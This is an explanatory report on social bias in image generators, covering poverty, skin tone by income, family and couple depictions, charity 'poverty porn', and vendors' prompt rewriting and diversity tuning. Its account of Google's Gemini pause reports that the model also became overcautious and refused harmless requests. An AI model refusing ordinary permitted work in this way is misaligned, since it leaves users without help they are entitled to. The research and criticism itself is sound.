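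Elhosary also found other patterns relevant to homelessness, though only through a qualitative reading of the images. DALL-E 3 placed poverty in Western countries in cities, and poverty elsewhere in rural or slum-like places. Old people were rare in most of her images and appeared mainly in negative contexts, including poverty. Poor women seldom appeared unless she asked for them, and the images often romanticised them. It is reasonable to expect similar patterns for "a homeless person", but that prompt still needs to be tested.

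In autumn 2025, a prank brought AI-generated images of homeless men to a large audience. People used AI tools to add a scruffy stranger to a photo of their own home, then sent it to a parent or partner, and some recipients called the police. Police in Salem, Massachusetts, warned that the prank dehumanised homeless people and could lead officers to enter a house expecting a real burglary. The prank relies on a stereotype of the homeless man as an intruder, but it's poor evidence of what models show by default, because the pranksters chose what to request and which picture to send.

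### The same job, a poorer family

For newer commercial models, the best evidence comes from prompts that mention income. In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) studied colourism, unequal treatment by skin tone within and between racial groups. They asked three models for ID-card portraits of people in 210 occupations, each "from a high income family" and then "from a low income family". They repeated each pair with a stricter prompt that asked for no make-up, a neutral expression and a plain background. The language model GPT-5 mini then rated the skin tone in each of the 2,515 usable images on the Monk scale.

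| Model | Light skin, high income | Light skin, low income | Average Monk score, high income | Average Monk score, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 100% | 83.7% | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 97.9% | 59.7% | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Grok 2 Image | 91.4% | 65.0% | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| All three | 96.4% | 69.4% | – | – |

"Light" here means a Monk score of 1 to 5. The difference for GPT-5 Image Mini looks larger in the percentages than in the averages, partly because many of its low-income portraits fall near the cut-off, where a small change in tone moves a portrait from "light" to "dark". The averages are a better guide, and they differ by about one and a half steps for Gemini and GPT and by 0.8 of a step for Grok.

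The comparison is good because each occupation appears with both incomes. Some job titles hint at a region, such as "boda boda driver", an East African motorcycle taxi rider, but the same titles appear in both halves of the pair. The prompt also describes the family's income rather than the person's own, so an accountant who grew up poor may be well off now. The models still changed the accountant's skin tone.

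It's less clear how much of the gap comes from the labeller, GPT-5 mini. On real photographs, it was off by an average of 0.93 steps on the Monk skin tone scale, while 60 human volunteers were off by 1.46. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out over hundreds of images, but if GPT-5 mini tends to rate people in shabby clothes as darker-skinned, that bias would add to the gap. The stricter prompts remove some of the cues that could cause this bias, though not the clothes. With those prompts, the gap was still 1.4 steps for Gemini, 1.5 for GPT and 0.6 for Grok. Having people rate a few hundred of the generated pairs, with the clothes cropped out, would mostly settle how much the labeller contributes.

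Maurya and colleagues say that the stricter wording modestly reduced the effect of income. The gap shrank in all three models, but the confidence interval for each reduction includes zero, so the reductions may be due to chance.

Monk scores shouldn't be compared between studies. Using a pixel-based method, Balestri measured an average of 5.14 for the same Gemini model's images of "a person", darker than Maurya and colleagues' average for people from low-income families.

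The researchers also say the models amplify stereotypes, but they have no baseline for measuring amplification. As they point out, darker skin is associated with lower earnings in many countries, so even a perfectly representative set of portraits would show some gap. They found a skew that matches a stereotype, but whether it is larger than the real difference is unknown and would depend on the country.

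### High-paid and low-paid jobs

Prompts can imply class without mentioning money, for example by naming a job. Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) compared images of seven jobs considered well paid in the United States with images of seven considered badly paid. Lighter-skinned people were the majority in images of every well-paid job. Darker-skinned people made up 70% of the fast-food workers and 68% of the social workers in the images, although 70% of American fast-food workers and 65% of American social workers are White.

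Stable Diffusion's images of CEOs and lawyers were much closer to reality in skin tone. More than 80% of the people it generated for those jobs had lighter skin, and more than 80% of Americans in those jobs are White. The model seems to have exaggerated skin tone disparities most in the lowest-paying jobs, but it exaggerated gender disparities in high-paying jobs too. Women made up about 3% of the judges it generated, compared with 34% of real American judges.

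Bloomberg acknowledges that the skin-tone comparison is rough, because the labour statistics record race rather than skin tone. They also count many Latino workers as White, including some whom Bloomberg's method would have classified as darker-skinned. This might explain part of the mismatch for fast-food workers, though probably not all of it.

Bianchi and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's images of cooks and chefs, who do similar work, though chefs earn nearly twice as much in the United States. Most of the cooks in the images were non-White and most of the chefs were White. Among real US workers, a larger share of cooks than chefs are White. The images followed the prestige of the jobs rather than exaggerating a real racial difference between them.

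Later studies found the same general pattern, but not in every model. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, White people made up 70% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images for high-income roles and 43% for low-income ones, while the share of Latino people rose from 3% to 32%. The paper's low-income list includes teachers and farmers, so "low-income" is a loose label. FLUX.1, a newer model, showed no link between race and pay, but only because it produced very few people who weren't White for either group. The gender difference remained, with men making up 98% of people in high-income roles and 79% in low-income ones.

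*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) also reports that models including SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, show people in high-status jobs with lighter skin and people in low-status jobs with darker skin.

A model could produce this pattern by showing people of different races in different jobs, or by giving lighter skin to people in better-paid jobs within the same racial group. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* tested the second possibility in images from Flux Schnell, a fast version of FLUX, using figures that a classifier labelled as Black. Lighter skin had no statistically significant link with a job's median earnings. The test covered only one model and could have missed a weak link, but it suggests that auditors should check for the two patterns separately.

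### Cars, houses and roads

A picture can suggest poverty through objects as well as people. Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for photos of an American, an Ethiopian and an Iraqi man, each "with his car". The American's car was shiny and new, while the other two men's cars were broken or in bad condition, though the prompts didn't mention condition. Because these prompts name a nationality, they don't test the model's default.

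The researchers then tried to remove the poverty by changing the wording of prompts about houses. When they asked for an African man and his house, the images showed a simple hut or a broken structure. Asking for "his fancy house" or "his mansion" produced much the same building. When they asked for "a wealthy African man and his house", the house stayed the same but the man wore a suit.

Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures from the web, which probably included some of African mansions. When the researchers typed "African man and his mansion" into Google Image Search, they found a man in opulent African clothes in front of an ornate house. Such pictures may still have been too rare for the model to learn what an African mansion looks like.

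DALL-E 2 similarly drew a plainer, more worn house for an African man than for an American man. When the prompt put both men next to the same house, the house looked American and was in good condition.

All of these tests date from 2022, and the researchers gave no counts for them or for their crime prompts. A recent study scored far more images.

Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, generated 160,000 images with four open models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5, and FLUX.1. Their prompts combined ten everyday things, such as a house, a stove or a dog, with 16 countries, as in "a photo of a car in Nigeria". For each combination, each model made 250 images. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then gave every image two scores from 1 to 5:

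- affluence, from impoverished (1) to luxury (5), for the wealth that the whole picture suggests
- maintenance, from severely damaged (1) to excellent (5), for the physical condition of the main object

Scores for affluence and maintenance usually rise together, but not always. A luxury sports car in Egypt scored 5 for affluence but 2 for maintenance, because there was dust on the bonnet. A clay pot on muddy ground in Nigeria scored 1 for affluence and 4 for maintenance.

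The images portrayed India, Nigeria and Colombia as the poorest, with average scores of 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for maintenance. They portrayed Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom as the richest, with averages of 3.53 and 4.30. Across the models, 77% of the images of cars in Nigeria showed a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of those in the United States showed a paved one. Dense buildings appeared in the background of 57% of the images for India and 17% of those for the United Arab Emirates.

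Some of this reflects real differences. Nigeria is poorer than the United States, and many of its roads are unpaved. But a large sample of real photos of cars in Nigeria would be a better baseline for these images than a count of all roads, because cars and photographers are concentrated in towns. If 40% of those photos showed dirt roads, the generated images would still show them far too often.

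The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of country. FLUX.1's images averaged 3.82 for affluence over all 16 countries, higher than the average across the models for the three richest-looking countries. Stable Diffusion 2.1's averaged 2.41, barely above the average for the three poorest-looking ones.

The ranking of countries was also less clear in FLUX.1's images, because nearly everything in them looked polished, with an average maintenance score of 4.73 out of 5. The model avoids showing Nigeria as run-down, but it also hardly ever shows an ordinary old stove or a scratched car in any country. Basu and colleagues considered whether an ideal model should make every country look prosperous or show the full range of conditions. They chose the full range, and FLUX.1 does badly by that standard.

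To measure range, they calculated how evenly the images were spread over the five levels:

diversity score = (effective number of levels − 1) ÷ (5 − 1)

The effective number of levels is 1 if every image gets the same score and 5 if the images are spread evenly over all five scores. If half the images of Indian houses score 2 and the other half score 3, the effective number is 2 and the diversity score is 0.25. The models' diversity scores averaged about 0.35 for affluence, or 2.4 levels. FLUX.1 scored only 0.15 for maintenance, or 1.6 levels.

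They also scored GeoDE, a collection of real photographs that people in different countries took of everyday objects. Its maintenance diversity was 0.61, or about 3.4 levels, much more than the models produced. But its affluence diversity was only slightly higher than theirs. Low variety in affluence may therefore come partly from the subjects, since a photo of a bag or a dog reveals little about anyone's income. The evidence that the models lack variety is much stronger for physical condition than for wealth.

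The scores also depend on what Gemini counts as a sign of wealth. To check this, Basu and colleagues asked people in the countries concerned to rate 40 images each of their own country. These ratings agreed fairly well with Gemini's, with correlations of 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance. But they couldn't find enough raters in Turkey or in Nigeria, one of the three countries that came out poorest. This matters because someone who cooks in clay by choice might not see the clay pot as a sign of extreme poverty. If Gemini scores traditional objects as poor wherever they appear, some of Nigeria's low score comes from Gemini's scoring rather than from the images.

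### Poverty pictures for charities

Charities have long argued about "poverty porn", meaning pictures that exploit people's misery to attract attention or donations. Image generators can produce such pictures cheaply and without photographing anyone.

Early tests suggested that image models would repeat old charity clichés. In 2023, Arsenii Alenichev, who studies global health images, and two colleagues reported in *The Lancet Global Health* that they had asked the image generator Midjourney for Black African doctors treating suffering White children. The children almost always came out Black. Midjourney could draw Black doctors and White children separately, but it rarely combined them in this scene, which reverses a familiar picture of who helps and who needs help. The tests used a 2023 model, so they can't show what Midjourney produces now.

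Down (2025) reported in the *Guardian* article *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies* that generated pictures of extreme poverty were flooding stock photo sites, and that leading health charities were increasingly using them. Noah Arnold of Fairpicture, a Swiss organisation that promotes ethical images of global development, told the paper that some organisations were using AI images and others were experimenting with them. Schonauer (2025), in *Trending*, reproduced an AI-generated image from the charity Plan International. The United Nations removed a video that mixed real footage with generated re-enactments of sexual violence, according to the Particle.news digest *AI 'Poverty Porn' Spreads From Stock Sites to Aid Campaigns*.

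Alenichev has collected more than 100 of these images. In DESIblitz's *The images replicate the visual grammar of poverty*, he says they repeat "children with empty plates, cracked earth, stereotypical visuals". He and several co-authors used "poverty porn 2.0" in the title of a 2025 journal comment, *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*.

The collection shows that such images exist and that organisations have used them, but not how common they are, since nobody has sampled charity campaigns at random and counted. It is also weak evidence about the models' defaults, because an image that matches the prompt "starving African child with an empty plate" doesn't show what the model adds by itself. The pictures on a stock site depend on the seller's choice of prompt, the model's associations and the buyers' tastes, and the finished image doesn't show how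 much each contributed.

A serious argument for using generated images is that a real photograph of a hungry child or a survivor of abuse can follow that person for life, and someone who depends on a charity for food may not feel free to refuse a photographer. According to Down's report, charities use AI images partly because of cost and concern over consent. Labelling can also prevent outright deception. In *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, Benest (2025) notes that the pictures on sale are clearly marked as AI, but he finds this more alarming because it means buyers know what they're getting and want it anyway.

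Concern about consent is a reason not to photograph a particular child, but it doesn't justify generating images of empty plates and cracked earth. A charity could just as easily request a picture of a mother arguing with a clinic receptionist, or of a family repairing a roof. If the model keeps adding rags and dust to those scenes, as Stable Diffusion kept drawing a hut when asked for a mansion, the charity will have to reject many images or hire a photographer.

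## What does a family look like to an image model?

An image model given the prompt "a photo of a family" has to fill in relationships as well as people, including which adults are a couple, what kind of home they share, and who is holding the baby.

Counting parents individually doesn't show how they are paired. Half of the parents are women in a set of 100 pictures that each show a mother and a father, and also in a set with 50 pictures of two mothers and 50 of two fathers. Similarly, 100 couples with one White and one Black partner include the same number of White and Black people as 50 White couples and 50 Black couples. An auditor therefore has to label each family as a whole, as well as the people in it.

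A set of images can also vary a lot in one respect and hardly at all in another. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), language models rewrote a "happy couple" prompt to make the images more diverse. ChatGPT's prompts made half of the couples same-sex, while Claude's varied their ethnicity and age.

### Loving families and divorced families

*Hidden Bias in the Machine*, by Sedat and Vedat Porikli, has the most striking result on race in family pictures. They chose 160 topics, including jobs, emotions, places, life events and families, and worded each in several ways. They generated over 16,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and Flux-1 (2024), about 50 per topic from each model, and collected 8,000 more from Google Image Search using the same prompts. Several people then labelled the images for race, gender, age and body type.

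The researchers divided the family prompts into positive ones, such as "a loving family", and negative ones, such as "a divorced family".

| Model and prompts | White | Black | East Asian | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, positive | 90% | 3% | 7% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, negative | 29% | 2% | 19% | 40% |
| Flux-1, positive | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flux-1, negative | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

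The 61-point drop in the White share in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is too large to be chance. Even with only 50 images in each group, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way.

The cause of the change is harder to identify. The figures pool all the negative family prompts, so one or two of them could account for most of the change. If there were five such prompts and two always produced Latino families, the pooled share would be 40% even if the other three never did.

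It also isn't clear which social belief the images match. Latino families are usually stereotyped as large and close, which is nearly the opposite of divorced. In the same model, the Latino share rose from 3% or less for positive emotions to 33% for negative ones, so the model may link Latino people with unhappy pictures more generally. Labelling could also account for some of the shift, because raters in other studies often confused Latino faces with those of other groups, and the Poriklis don't report how often their labellers agreed.

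Flux-1 shows no such shift. Its family percentages are all multiples of 5, which suggests only about 20 images per group, but that is enough to rule out a drop like the one in Stable Diffusion. If 19 out of 20 negative family images show White people, the true share is very unlikely to be below 75%. The paper concludes that the biases it found, including those in family structures, apply to both models, but its own table contradicts this for race in family pictures. Flux-1 showed almost only White people in both loving and divorced families, so it avoids the contrast but rarely shows anyone else.

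The study provides little evidence about family structure because the researchers didn't count parents or children. They also had no label for mixed-race families, and they discarded distorted images without reporting how many. Older versions of Stable Diffusion often mangled small faces, so the researchers were probably more likely to discard crowded family pictures than portraits.

The results for places carried over to Flux-1 better than the results for families. For positive prompts such as "a beautiful town", 99% of both models' images showed Western places. For negative prompts, including ones about slums and underdeveloped areas, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 37% African, 33% Western and 8% Asian places. The Middle Eastern share is 27% in the paper's table but 21% in its text. The lower figure is more likely right, because the table's row adds up to 105%. Flux-1 reportedly showed a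 similar trend.

All of Stable Diffusion 1.5's wedding images had Western settings, as did 94% of its funeral images. Nearly all of Flux-1's images of "a smiling baby" showed White babies.

### A mother and a father

In 2022, Bianchi and colleagues included "a happy couple" and "a happy family" among the ten descriptors they gave to Stable Diffusion. They described the people in the results as "straight-passing", meaning each couple looked like a man and a woman. They found the same with DALL-E, despite the protections OpenAI had added.

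As with their crime prompts, they published examples but no counts. Their template also produced the strange prompt "a photo of the face of a happy family", though they say other wordings gave similar results.

"Straight-passing" is more accurate than "straight" because a picture can't show anyone's sexual orientation. A woman beside a man may be bisexual, and two women with a toddler may be a couple, sisters, or a mother and her friend. A family audit can therefore count pairs of adults who look like two women or two men, but not gay parents. When Dai and colleagues ran their paired prompts on sexual orientation, the automatic judges recognised both requested attributes in at most 8% of cases, and they labelled over 90% of the images from neutral prompts "neither".

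Hurley (2024), in *Generative AI's Family Portraits of Whiteness*, compared family portraits from three platforms by interpreting their visual signs. She sorted the flaws into three kinds of "hallucination": plain errors, distorted views of reality, and what she calls "regimes of Whiteness". The third category is useful because it covers pictures with nothing visibly wrong in them. A single portrait of a White family looks fine, and the problem appears only when portrait after portrait shows a White family. But a close reading can't show how often that happens.

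### Romantic couples, one phrase at a time

Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed counts in *Exclusive Flux*, though they studied couples more than families. They started with the prompt "a photo taken with a Nikon Z9 of a romantic couple" and changed one phrase at a time. Fifteen variations added a place, nationality, age or family, and fourteen used words for LGBTQ+ people or relationships. The team generated 160 images for each of the 30 prompts, or 4,800 in total.

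| Prompt | Man and woman | Two women | Two men |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a romantic couple" | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0% |
| "... with their family" | 88.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| "... at a Pride Parade" | 75.0% | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| "a romantic same-sex couple" | 82.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| "a romantic LGBTQ+ couple" | 80.6% | 1.9% | 13.8% |
| "a romantic queer couple" | 57.5% | 0.6% | 35.6% |
| "a romantic gay couple" | 17.5% | 0% | 79.4% |
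| "a romantic lesbian couple" | 24.4% | 74.4% | 0% |

The remaining images showed at least one person who looked non-binary, or the wrong number of adults.

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Same-sex couples are a small minority of all couples, so five pairs of women in 160 images isn't obviously too few. And even if the true rate for pairs of men were as high as about 2%, a sample of this size could plausibly contain none.

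The explicit requests are much stronger evidence of a problem. "Same-sex couple" has only one plain meaning, and the model got it wrong more than four times out of five. It did far better with "gay" and "lesbian", so it could draw two men or two women together, but it didn't do so reliably when given the more formal term. Someone who types "a same-sex couple with their children" for a school leaflet could easily get a mother and a father.

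Nationality made almost no difference. The researchers chose countries with different levels of acceptance of same-sex relationships, including Spain, where acceptance is high, and Morocco, where such relationships are a crime. A man and a woman appeared in 96.3% of the images for Spain and 95.6% of those for Morocco, a difference of one image.

The prompt "A romantic couple with their family" could include the couple's parents or grown-up children, but at least 92.5% of the 160 images showed exactly two adults. Twelve showed either one adult or more than two, and the study doesn't report these separately. The model seems to nearly always depict a couple's family as their children.

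In 96.9% of the lesbian couples, both women looked conventionally feminine. The researchers find this surprising, since a familiar stereotype pairs a feminine woman with a masculine one. But they judged gender by conventional appearance, so they may have labelled some masculine women as men and counted those couples as heterosexual.

They also found that 54.4% of the men in gay couples were partly or fully nude, compared with 14.7% of heterosexual men. But most of the gay men came from prompts containing words such as "gay" and "queer", while many of the heterosexual men came from prompts about topics such as shopping and holidays. Comparing "a gay couple shopping" with "a straight couple shopping" would be fairer.

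The researchers describe the model as Flux, but they used Fluxmania V, a version that a user had shared on the website CivitAI. Its maker's choices could have affected both the couples and their clothes, so the official Flux models might give different results. Naming a professional camera may also have made the pictures look more like commercial photo shoots.

### Mothers indoors, fathers with an iguana

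A picture of a family shows what role each person has as well as who belongs to it. In *Generative Imaginaries of Australia*, Leaver and Srdarov (2025) tested how five commercial tools (Adobe Firefly, Dream Studio, DALL-E 3, Meta AI and Midjourney) depicted Australian life. In May 2024 they entered 55 short prompts into each tool, using the default settings, and collected about 700 images.

*'Australiana' images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches* describes the families as overwhelmingly White, suburban and heterosexual. The prompt "An Australian mother" usually produced a blonde White woman holding a baby in a peaceful living room. "An Australian father" always produced a White man, more often outdoors, playing with children or holding an animal. One father had an iguana, which isn't native to Australia. No Aboriginal mothers appeared unless the prompt asked for them.

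Unlike the other four tools, Firefly showed only Asian women as Australian mothers, and it placed them outside the home, sometimes without any sign of a child. Averaging the results across all five tools would have hidden this difference.

These are marked prompts, and the samples are small. The 700 images average about 12 per prompt across all five tools. Even if all 12 images of fathers show White men, the tools could still produce other fathers up to a quarter of the time. *Generative AI Glitches*, a related article from the same project, explains that the researchers kept one image from tools that returned one and all four from tools that returned four, so the latter have more influence on the overall impression. Tools were also more likely to refuse prompts containing "child" or "children", which could leave gaps in any study of families.

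The houses differed as well as the people. For "an Australian's house", Meta AI drew a brick house with a lawn and a swimming pool. For "an Aboriginal Australian's house", it drew a grass-roofed hut on red dirt with a fire pit in front. In August 2025, Leaver and Srdarov tried both prompts again in ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5. They got a red-brick suburban house for the first and a cartoonish hut in the outback for the second. They had only one picture for each prompt, but the pair shows that a newer system could still produce the contrast.

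### Career and family

In *T2IAT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapted a psychological test that measures how strongly people associate women with family and men with careers. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1, now an old model, the prompt "a person focusing on ...", completed with words for career or family. They also used versions of the prompt that specified a man or a woman.

They then ran a resemblance test with CLIP. A neutral image's lean towards men is its average similarity to the images of men minus its average similarity to the images of women, and the effect size compares the leans for career and family:

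effect size = (average lean for career − average lean for family) ÷ standard deviation of the leans

The effect size was 0.639, between the conventional values for a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8). Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in 1,000. If both sets of leans follow a bell curve, a career image would lean further towards men than a family image about two times out of three.

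Three students also looked at 20 neutral images for each concept. They associated 75% of the career images and 40% of the family images with men. The family images were close to an even split, so most of the contrast came from the career images. The test shows that the model associated men more with careers than with family, but it can't show whether a mother does the cooking in a picture of a whole household.

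A much larger study of activities shows a similar gap. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) gave five models 3,217 gender-neutral prompts about everyday life and generated 200 images per prompt with each model. The images followed traditional gender roles in the household. Women appeared mostly in scenes of care and contact with other people, and men in scenes of technical or physical work.

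But the researchers removed every image with no people or with people of different genders, leaving about 2.3 million of the 3.2 million images. This simplified the gender labels but also removed every picture of a mother and father together. A model could show women doing the laundry when they appear alone but show couples sharing it, or the reverse, and the researchers couldn't have detected the difference from the remaining images.

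### Families that audits haven't counted

No one seems to have published counts of how often a plain "family" prompt produces a single parent, a grandparent, a disabled parent or parents of different races.

An auditor could easily test whether a model leaves out single parents by comparing its images for "a photo of a family" and "a photo of a parent and their children". If the second prompt often produces one adult and the first almost never does, the model can draw single parents but doesn't do so by default when asked for a family. If both prompts produce two adults, the model has trouble drawing one parent alone. The auditor should also include "a small family", in case the word "family" makes the model fill the frame with people.

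Disabled parents are harder to count, since deafness, chronic pain and many other disabilities don't show in a photo. When Dai and colleagues asked for opposite attributes relating to disability, both were recognisable in at most 6% of cases. An image can also show a disabled person in the wrong role. Bianchi and colleagues asked DALL-E for "a disabled woman leading a meeting" and got a woman who seemed to be listening to someone else. A similar test for families might use the prompt "a disabled father putting his daughter to bed" and check whether he is looking after her or she is looking after him. Vonderhaar and colleagues cite work by Santinele Martino and others, who found that image models showed disabled people as childlike and without sexuality. If that pattern holds in family pictures, disabled people would appear as someone's child more often than as someone's partner or parent.

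To test for mixed-race couples, an auditor would need to record both partners' perceived race in every picture. Dai and colleagues' wedding scene is the closest thing to a test of family defaults in current models. Given its prompt, GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and two other models all showed White couples. But the scene is a single example that the researchers chose because it was typical of the problem, and it can't test for same-sex couples because the prompt mentions a woman in a wedding dress and a groom.

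### Stock photos have the same habits

In defense of image models, one could argue that photographers and their customers had already narrowed the picture of family life. Figures from Getty Images, which licenses photos to advertisers and publishers, support this. *We Are Family* (Fredrick, 2023) reports that 72% of Getty's popular family pictures focus on young heterosexual parents with young children. Fewer than 1% show LGBTQ+ families, and interracial families are among the least common. Multigenerational families make up 11% of popular family downloads, although almost 20% of Americans live in such households.

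The parents' roles are also familiar, with mothers more likely to be cooking while fathers have fun outdoors, much as in the Australian study. Getty also reports that women appear in over 77% of pictures of families in the kitchen, but this is limited evidence of who cooks, because any picture of a mother and father together includes a woman.

Getty has first-hand data, but its article encourages customers to use more varied family pictures, which Getty sells. The article doesn't give the number of pictures or explain how they were classified. The figures also don't quite add up. Getty says that coupled parents are twice as common as single parents, but if the 72% were all couples, single parents would make up another 36%, for a total of 108%. Either the 72% includes some parents shown alone, or the two figures come from different sets of pictures.

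Popular downloads also show what customers chose, which may differ from what photographers offered and from what the models learned, so they're a reasonable guide to commercial taste but a poor baseline for measuring amplification. No study has compared generated families with Getty's using the same labels, so it's unknown how the range of families in the two sets compares.

*Hidden Bias in the Machine* compares generated images with Google Image Search results. Racial differences between positive and negative prompts were much smaller in the search results, including for families, though the paper gives no separate family figures. For attractive places, 62% of Google's images were Western, 30% Asian and 8% Middle Eastern, while each model's images were 99% Western. Existing photographs may explain why a model prefers a mother, a father and two children, but they less easily explain why Stable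 Diffusion 1.5 changed a family's race when the parents were divorced.

Stock sites now sell AI-generated pictures as well as photographs. Xtra Magazine reports that a user of Adobe's stock site complained that the partners in AI-generated gay and lesbian couples looked like mirror images of each other, as if they were related. Ordinary stock photos of LGBTQ+ people also contain clichés. According to Getty Images' *Content Spotlight*, nearly a third rely on rainbow flags or show gay men as feminine or flamboyant, and pictures of LGBTQ+ parents are especially scarce.

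Even if a model matched Getty's 72%, its users would see less variety than Getty's customers do. On a page of 50 Getty search results for "family", about 14 would show something other than young heterosexual parents with young children. Someone who asks an image generator for one picture of a family would see only that picture, and 72% of the time it would show the usual kind of family.

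## What happens when the system rewrites the prompt or adds diversity?

When someone types "a photo of a family" into a chatbot, the chatbot's language model usually writes its own, often much longer, description of a family, and the image model works from that. If the longer description mentions a South Asian father, the user may never find out that the language model added that detail.

### From the user's words to the image

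OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document on the product's tests and safeguards, gives a fairly full account of what happened to a request in ChatGPT:

1. The chat model could refuse it.
2. Classifiers and lists of blocked words checked the text.
3. The chat model rewrote the text, following hidden instructions from OpenAI, known as a system prompt. It added detail to vague requests, removed the names of public figures and gave people specific attributes.
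4. DALL-E 3 made an image from the rewritten text.
5. More classifiers checked the image and could block it.

These steps are harder to separate in newer products. Since March 2025, ChatGPT has had an image generator built into the chat model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a "thinking" mode can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before generating an image.

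An auditor can reach an image model in three ways, and each tests something different.

| Route | What the auditor tests | What the auditor can see |
|---|---|---|
| The app | The whole product, including the account's personalisation settings | Usually only the image or a refusal |
| A programming interface (API) | The image model, the filters and any rewriting on that route | Sometimes the rewritten prompt too |
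| Downloaded weights | The model and any instruction built into it | Everything, and the auditor can change it |

OpenAI warned that DALL-E 3's safeguards sometimes differed between the app and the API, which could lead to different results. Downloading a model removes the company's filters, but the prompt may still be changed, because some open models use a language model with its own built-in instruction.

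### OpenAI's changes and Google's pause

In July 2022, OpenAI changed DALL-E 2 so that its images would better reflect the world's population when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without naming race or gender. OpenAI reported in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. It gave no percentages. If the figure compares simple shares, at most about 8% of users said this before the change, and the share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

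Early testers' DALL-E 3 images mostly showed young White women, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT, which rewrites the prompts, to describe more diverse people. Early versions sometimes overdid it, adding people to scenes and giving human features to things that weren't human. OpenAI also scored several set-ups on how well they produced the rewriting it wanted. Tuning the hidden instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewriting program raised it to 77.1. The company launched with the much weaker 64.0 version to keep the system fast and simple. The scores only have meaning relative to one another.

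According to *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), Derek Leben obtained some of the hidden instructions in December 2023, and he and Vincent Conitzer then described them publicly. The instructions directed the chat model to give people a gender and an ancestry, and to choose among ancestries with "EQUAL probability". That rule was gone by the following month, so two audits of the prompt "a criminal" run a few weeks apart could have tested the system under different rules.

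In February 2024, Google suspended images of people in its Gemini app, about three weeks after adding them. Gemini had produced racially diverse groups of Nazi-era German soldiers and non-White Founding Fathers, as MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) describes. Raghavan (2024), writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff the results were "completely unacceptable".

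People often cite Gemini as a case of hidden prompt rewriting, and it may have been one. Raghavan's account doesn't show which part of the system failed, because he wrote only of "tuning", which could mean several things.

A historically absurd image doesn't prove that anyone added a diversity rule. In *When a black viking meets a black slave trader*, published by Africa Is a Country, Alenichev and two colleagues describe giving Midjourney the prompt "British slave trader" 100 times. Black people appeared as the traders in 96 of the images, and as the owners in 81 of 100 images for "British slave owner". A model that has learned to connect the word "slave" with pictures of Black people could make this mistake without a diversity rule.

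### What developers publish about their defaults

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) has the most detailed figures from a developer. The company gave DALL-E 3 and its replacement, GPT-4o image generation, prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and sampled each prompt 20 times.

| Images of individuals | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
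| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts with more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts with more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

GPT-4o's images were more varied overall, though East Asian people became rarer. The gender result is worse than "79% men" suggests, because for 54% of the prompts, all 20 images showed the same gender. OpenAI's other measure, Shannon entropy, shows the same thing. If *p* is the share of men for a prompt, then:

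entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The score is 0 when every image shows the same gender and 1 when the split is even. A 79–21 split would score 0.74, but GPT-4o scored only 0.27, about what a 95–5 split would score. The overall 79–21 split therefore seems to combine many prompts that nearly always produce men with a smaller number that nearly always produce women.

OpenAI's two documents also differ on the gender of the people DALL-E 3 shows by default. In 2023 the company said they were White, young and female, but in its 2025 test 86% were men. The early testers probably used prompts unlike "a doctor", and the tuning may also have affected the results. The 90% White figure is at least consistent with Cordero and colleagues' finding that DALL-E 3 drew mostly White criminals, although White people made up a much smaller share of that study's images overall. OpenAI doesn't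 report how many prompts it used or how accurate its labels were, so its figures are hard to reconcile with outside audits.

OpenAI also tested for the kind of mistake Gemini had made, using prompts such as "The founding fathers". The people in the images matched the expected group 97% of the time for GPT-4o and 92% for DALL-E 3. If a user explicitly names a group, OpenAI wants the model to comply even when the result is historically inaccurate. If the user doesn't, the company says it aims to show a relevant range of people, and eventually to adapt that range to the user's location.

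OpenAI's more recent system cards contain no such figures. The Images 2.0 card and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* report how often rule-breaking images get past the company's safeguards. For the main 2.5 model, that happened with 1.09% of prompts designed to cause trouble. This kind of test would probably not flag a hundred pictures of Black shoplifters, because each picture could be acceptable by itself.

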